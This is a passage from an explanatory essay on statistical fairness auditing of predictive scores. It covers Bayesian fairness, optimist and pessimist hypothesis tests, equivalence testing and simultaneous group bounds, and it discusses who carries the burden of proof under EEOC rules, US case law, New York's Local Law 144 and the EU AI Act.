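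The preface paradox fits better when an auditor checks many groups. Suppose each of 30 groups has a 97 percent probability of having a disparity within the tolerance. The auditor can reasonably accept that any one group is within the tolerance, but the probability that all 30 are is only about 40 percent if the groups are independent. Makinson proposes keeping conjunction as a "lossy" rule, which allows people to combine beliefs if they keep track of the accumulating risk of error. The simplest upper bound on that risk is the sum of the separate risks, which is 90 percent for the 30 groups. Without assuming independence, the auditor can therefore be sure only that the probability that all 30 are within the tolerance is at least 10 percent.

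### A Bayesian treatment

A Bayesian auditor can give each criterion a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it. If the base rates are known to be 50 and 40 percent, there are seven possibilities: exactly two criteria hold (three ways), exactly one holds (three ways), or none does. Suppose the auditor gives each possibility the same prior probability and, within each, uses a flat prior for the rates that possibility leaves open. Each criterion then starts with a probability of 3/7, or about 43 percent.

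After the audit of 100 people per group, the probability is about 10 percent for equal false positive rates, 50 percent for equal false negative rates and 75 percent for equal predictive values. The true case, in which both error rates differ and the predictive values are equal, has a probability of a little under 40 percent, and so does the case in which only the false positive rates differ. The case in which only the false negative rates differ has almost no probability left, because it requires both equal false positive rates and equal predictive values. Three separate failures to reject do not reveal these probabilities.

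Dimitrakakis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Fairness*, use such probabilities to make decisions. They assume that a decision-maker doesn't know the true relationship between people's features, groups and outcomes, but has a probability distribution over possible models of it. The decision-maker chooses the rule that maximises

(1 − λ) × expected utility − λ × expected unfairness,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to fairness. Unfairness is the rule's departure from balance, which here means that among people with the same outcome, decisions do not depend on group. The decision-maker calculates this departure under each possible model and then averages the results, weighted by the models' probabilities.

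A simpler method averages the models first and then measures unfairness in the average model, but this can hide a disparity. Suppose two models are equally likely, and a rule disadvantages group A by 10 points under one and group B by 10 points under the other. The disparities may cancel in the average model, even though the rule is unfair by 10 points whichever model is true.

Requiring exact balance under every possible model can be too strict. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that the only rule able to meet this requirement may be one that ignores people's features, such as a lottery, even if each model on its own would allow a more useful balanced rule. They also prove a version of the impossibility theorem and choose to pursue balance rather than calibration, partly because a rule that ignores people's features always satisfies balance, while calibration may be unattainable when the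 model is uncertain.

They compared the two methods on the COMPAS data, using 6,000 records for training and 1,214 for evaluation. The methods did equally well when only accurate prediction counted, and the Bayesian one did better once fairness had some weight. They caution that the evaluation set was rather small and that its rates are only estimates.

They also prove that if the decision-maker's beliefs are concentrated near the truth, a rule that is nearly balanced according to those beliefs is nearly balanced in fact. The guarantee is loose. Even if there is a 99 percent probability that every relevant rate is within one percentage point of its true value, the theorem allows an extra departure from balance of 0.32, summed over the eight combinations of two groups, two outcomes and two decisions.

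A small sample makes a significance test easier to pass, but averaging unfairness over the possible models reverses this effect. If an auditor's best estimate of a gap is zero with a standard deviation of 9 points, the expected size of the gap is about 7 points, since the true gap could lie on either side of zero. With a hundred times as much data, it would be about 0.7 points. A decision-maker who wants to show that expected unfairness is low therefore has a reason to collect more data.

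### What if exact equality is never true?

An auditor may reasonably object to testing for exact equality on the grounds that two real groups never have exactly the same error rate, so the only question is how large the differences are. But this objection doesn't justify believing that all the unrejected criteria hold. If every exact criterion is false, failing to reject one shows only that the audit was too small to detect the difference.

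Fairness criteria can conflict even when they only have to hold approximately. In the two-score example, the total violation is 0.076. If each group's average calibration error and both imbalances are at most t, this total cannot exceed 3t, so t must be at least about 2.5 percentage points. Shifting the scores without changing their total error therefore cannot bring every criterion within 2 points, whatever the tests show. A tolerance of 5 points is achievable, but the auditor needs the data to determine whether the score meets it.

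For the label, the auditor can calculate this directly. With known base rates and flat priors for the four error rates, the probability that a gap is at most 5 points is roughly 10 percent for false positive rates, 15 percent for false negative rates and 50 percent for predictive values. The probability that both error-rate gaps are that small is only about 1 percent.

The probability that the false negative rates are equal was 50 percent in the earlier calculation, but here the probability that they are even within 5 points of each other is only 15 percent. The results differ because the prior probability of exact equality was 43 percent in the earlier calculation and is zero in this one. The second calculation is the right one for anyone who thinks that exact equality is never true. It implies that when an audit rejects no criterion, each error rate probably differs between the groups by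 more than 5 points.

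## Who should carry the burden of proof in a fairness audit?

An auditor who examines 100 people from each group in the two-score example can neither reject equal false positive rates nor show that the rates are close. A court still has to decide whether to keep using the score. With the same data, the court keeps using it if critics have to prove that it is unfair, and stops if the developer has to prove that it is fair.

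### The optimist's and pessimist's tests

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) turns these two positions into hypothesis tests. The optimist presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, much as a criminal court presumes a defendant innocent. The pessimist presumes that it is unfair. Both tests use a standard c, the lowest acceptable performance for any group. The paper measures performance by accuracy, the share of correct predictions, but other measures would work too.

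Suppose a model has accuracy m among the n members of a group in the audit. The optimist passes the model at any standard up to

m + 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n),

while the pessimist passes it only up to

m − 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n).

The square root is the standard error of the accuracy. The factor 1.64 gives each test a 5 percent significance level. If there are several groups, the lowest of their limits applies to the whole model.

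For example, suppose the standard is 70 percent and the model is right about 12 of the 20 people in a small group. Its accuracy there is 60 percent, with a standard error of 11 points, so the limits are 42 and 78 percent. The optimist passes the model and the pessimist fails it. With 500 people and the same accuracy, the limits would be 56 and 64 percent, and the optimist would fail it too. The pessimist can also fail a good model. If the model were right about 16 of the 20 people, the lower limit would be 65 percent, still below the standard. At an observed accuracy of 80 percent, the pessimist would pass the model only if the group had at least 44 people.

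The formula works badly for very small groups, which Himmelreich and colleagues most want to protect. In one of their data sets, a group with a single member has a lower limit of −11 percent. A worse problem is that the estimated standard error is zero when every prediction is right. The pessimist would therefore accept a model as perfect after three correct predictions out of three, although an exact calculation gives a lower limit of only 37 percent.

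Both tests also replace equality with sufficiency, the view that fairness requires everyone to have enough rather than the same amount. This largely avoids the impossibility theorem, which is about equality between groups. In the two-score example, both error rates are below 40 percent in both groups, and the positive predictive value is 70 percent in each. The label therefore meets a standard of at most 40 percent for each error rate and at least 60 percent for predictive value, even though the base rates differ. But the groups' error rates still differ, and under a sufficiency standard those gaps are not unfair.

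### Small groups and incentives

Himmelreich and colleagues set out three requirements for a fairness measure. It should not hold some groups to a lower standard, it should apply one idea of fairness consistently, and it should not reward people for collecting less data or for making predictions they know to be wrong.

They argue that the older remedy of weighting each gap by the group's size fails the first and last of these. Kearns and colleagues proposed it because estimates for small groups are unreliable. But if the limit on the weighted gap is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1 percent of the data has no protection, since even a gap of 100 percentage points would be within the limit.

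The weighting can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is right 85 percent of the time overall, but only 15 percent of the time for a group that makes up 1 percent of the data. The weighted gap is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007, and the model passes. If the auditor adds members of this group until it makes up 20 percent of the data, the weighted gap rises to 0.14 and the model fails, although it is no worse than before. When Himmelreich and colleagues added records from small groups alone, the weighted gap usually rose, but when they added records from everyone, it stayed level or fell. An auditor could avoid this problem by using the group's share of the population instead of its share of the sample, but this would not help a group that is also small in the population.

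The optimist's test has its own incentive problem. More data will eventually reveal any group for which a model falls short of the standard, so the developer has a reason to "look the other way". Himmelreich and colleagues checked for this perverse incentive in 18 data sets by training models on 10 to 100 percent of the records from the group that set the limit. They found no sign of it, and the optimist's limit tended to rise with more data.

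This experiment does not really test the concern, because the researchers used the extra records for training, which tends to improve a model. They also measured accuracy partly on records the models had already seen. The incentive problem arises when an auditor collects more cases to test a model that stays the same. In the example above, where accuracy stays at 60 percent, the optimist's limit falls from 78 to 64 percent as the group grows from 20 to 500 people. The pessimist's limit rises from 42 to 56 percent, so a developer who faces the pessimist has a reason to collect more data.

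### Showing that a gap is small

Equivalence testing starts from the pessimistic presumption that groups differ. The null hypothesis is that the gap between them is at least a tolerance t, in either direction, and the auditor tries to reject it. Singh and colleagues note that organisations auditing their own models might prefer to swap the hypotheses like this, because they could then conclude that a model is fair.

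The usual method is two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level. One tests the hypothesis that the gap is t or more, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is −t or less. The auditor rejects both exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −t and t. If the true gap is outside the tolerance, the auditor will wrongly certify that it is within it at most about 5 percent of the time.

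An auditor who certifies a score only if it passes such a test on every criterion doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. If the score is outside the tolerance on even one criterion, it will pass that criterion's test, and therefore all of the tests, at most 5 percent of the time. Ordinary tests of exact equality don't limit false certification in this way.

The table shows equivalence tests for two versions of the two-score example, the original score and one in which the designer shifted each group's scores by 2.5 points. The auditor tests the average calibration error in each group and the gaps in average score among positives and among negatives.

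| Score | Tolerance | 100 people per group | 5,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 points | Certifies nothing | Certifies average calibration but neither balance condition |
| Shifted | 5 points | Certifies nothing | Certifies everything in at least 93% of audits |
| Shifted | 2 points | Certifies nothing | Certifies everything in fewer than 0.1% of audits |

With 100 people per group, the standard errors are a little over 4 points and the 90 percent intervals extend about 7 points on either side of the estimates, so the intervals cannot fit within a 5-point tolerance even if every estimate is zero. The auditor needs roughly 200 people per group before any of these tests can succeed.

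More data would not make the 2-point tolerance achievable. By the linear bound, a score with errors this large must miss at least one criterion by about 2.5 points. A regulator who required proof that the score meets every criterion to within 2 points would in effect ban it.

### Certifying and flagging many groups

An auditor often wants to check dozens of overlapping groups, such as women, people under 25 and women under 25. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate bounds that hold for all the groups at once. They draw many random samples from the audit data, with replacement, and compare each group's disparity in each sample with its original estimate. They adjust these differences for group size and keep the largest one from each sample. The 95th percentile of these largest differences gives a margin of error for every group. In large samples,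 the chance that at least one bound is wrong is about 5 percent.

Cherian and Candès require stronger evidence to certify that a model performs adequately for a group than to flag a disparity that exceeds the tolerance. Their method limits the chance of issuing even one false certificate, but for flags it limits only the expected share that are false, for example to 10 percent. They argue that a false certificate does more harm than a false flag, though a developer sued over a false flag might disagree.

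In simulated data with a 10 percent target for false certificates, an audit of 100 cases certified only 15 percent of the groups that met the tolerance, while an audit of 1,600 cases certified 71 percent. The guarantee on false certificates is also approximate in small samples. In another simulation, 17 percent of audits with 400 cases issued at least one false certificate.

Cherian and Candès also applied their methods to 6,781 people in the COMPAS data. They flagged nearly every group under 25 for a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above average, which suggests the problem affected young defendants generally. They calculated with 90 percent confidence that, among people labelled high risk, Black defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants. The test on ProPublica's counts narrowly failed to reject equal predictive values,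 but it used a stricter significance level and a somewhat different set of people.

Cherian and Candès say their results validate Northpointe's claim of equal predictive values for several Black subgroups. A confidence interval can support that claim only if it is narrow enough to fit within an acceptable tolerance.

### Is there a fairer algorithm that works as well?

Since some disparity may be unavoidable, a court might ask whether it is larger than it needs to be. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) offers a test for this question, which arises in US disparate-impact cases. These cases concern policies that harm one group more than another, whatever the intention. The complainant must first show the disparity. The organisation can then defend the policy as necessary for a legitimate purpose, but it still loses if a less discriminatory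 policy would serve that purpose equally well.

The null hypothesis is that no better algorithm exists, so the burden is on the challenger. The analyst uses half the data to find a promising alternative and the other half to test it. The alternative must be significantly more accurate for each group and have a significantly smaller disparity. Because a determined challenger could keep re-splitting the data until one split gave the desired result, Auerbach and colleagues repeat the process several times and use the median P value, which must be below 0.025 for a 5 percent test.

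They applied the test to a hospital algorithm that chose 3 percent of patients for extra care, using records of 43,202 white and 5,582 Black patients. They measured accuracy by the average number of chronic illnesses among the patients chosen from each group, and unfairness by the gap between these averages. In the first of seven rounds, the chosen Black patients were sicker, averaging 6.33 illnesses compared with 5.14 for the chosen white patients. The alternative algorithm chose sicker patients from both groups and almost closed the gap, raising the averages to 7.44 and 7.35. The median P value over the seven rounds was 0.0001. Further tests showed that the hospital could reduce the disparity by 64 percent without losing accuracy for either group.

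When the researchers measured accuracy by health-care costs instead, the test did not reject the null hypothesis. This result is hard to interpret because there may be no better algorithm, too little data to confirm one, or a search method too weak to find one. The result also depends on the chosen measure of fairness, and an alternative algorithm that reduces one disparity may increase another.

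### How rules allocate the burden

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law against discrimination at work. Under guidelines from 1978, the EEOC (2024) generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer whose test has an adverse impact normally has to show that the test is valid for the job.

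Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. If an employer has not kept the required records and employs too few members of a group compared with the relevant labour market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data, which gives employers less reason to avoid collecting it.

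Courts also use significance tests. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about Texas grand juries, the Supreme Court said that in large samples a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make social scientists doubt that selection was random. Two standard deviations correspond roughly to the 5 percent significance level.

The four-fifths rule and a test of statistical significance can disagree. If an employer hires 8 of 20 applicants from one group and 12 of 20 from another, the ratio of the hiring rates is 0.67, below four-fifths, but the difference is 1.3 standard errors. If it hires 8,800 of 10,000 from one group and 9,000 of 10,000 from the other, the ratio is 0.98, but the difference is 4.5 standard errors. A similar conflict arose in Boston, where nearly 99 percent of Black police officers and more than 99 percent of white officers passed drug tests. In 2014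 a federal appeals court ruled that the statistically significant difference was enough to establish a disparity. According to a 2017 review cited by Auerbach and colleagues, three federal appeals courts opposed requiring a difference to matter in practice, six supported it and three had no clear precedent.

The federal government has recently moved the burden towards complainants. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that an April 2025 executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact claims lower priority. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the federal government on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because they could be liable for unequal outcomes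 regardless of their likely intent.

The Justice Department's opinion places the burden on plaintiffs, not employers, to prove that a practice is unreasonable and that it caused the disparity, but it does not amend the Civil Rights Act or end private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The article also reports that the EEOC plans to rescind its interpretation of the guidelines and that the government's agenda projected a final rule for November 2026. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to file reports on their workforces, which would make it harder for outsiders to detect a disparity.

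New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. It does not require them to prove that the tools are fair. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. The city's 2023 rules let the auditor leave a category out of the comparison if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio between selection rates, so an employer can comply even if the published disparity is large.

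The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on providers, who must examine the data behind high-risk systems for possible biases and show that the systems meet the act's requirements. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. If the EU formally recognises such a standard, it will presume that providers who follow it meet the requirements it covers. If such a standard accepted a non-significant difference as proof of fairness, providers with little data would find it easiest to comply.

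### Who gains from each default?

Presuming a score fair until an audit shows otherwise benefits whoever wants to use the score, especially when there is so little data that even large gaps often go undetected. This presumption hurts the people the score serves badly, and members of small groups are the least likely to have enough data to prove that the score treats them badly.

The pessimist's default protects these people, but it also favours large companies, which can afford large audits. It may even harm the groups it is supposed to protect. A clinic with few Native American patients might never be able to prove that a useful diagnostic tool works for them, and might have to withhold it.

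The best argument for the optimist is that auditors often cannot prove a score is fair. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 possible groups in Europe from a short list of attributes such as ethnicity, nationality and sexual orientation. Even if 44 people per group were enough, an audit would need more than 114,000 people, evenly spread across the groups. The alternative to a score is often a human decision-maker whose error rates nobody has tested. Rejecting the score until someone proves it fair would then favour a practice with no better evidence behind it.

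The pessimist can reply that the organisation using the score usually controls the records and can collect more most cheaply. The impossibility theorem also supports the pessimist. A defendant who is presumed innocent may be innocent, but a presumption that all of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions hold is false outside the theorem's exceptional cases. This argument does not rule out presuming that any single condition holds, and it does not justify demanding proof that all of them hold to within a very small tolerance.

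It therefore seems reasonable to let the burden depend on the stakes. Before a court uses a score to jail people, the developer should have to show that the gap in false positive rates between groups is within a stated tolerance. If the score only determines who gets a reminder letter, it is fairer to ask critics for evidence of harm. When the data are inconclusive and the tool may be valuable, a regulator could allow temporary use and withdraw permission if the organisation does not collect enough data by a fixed date.
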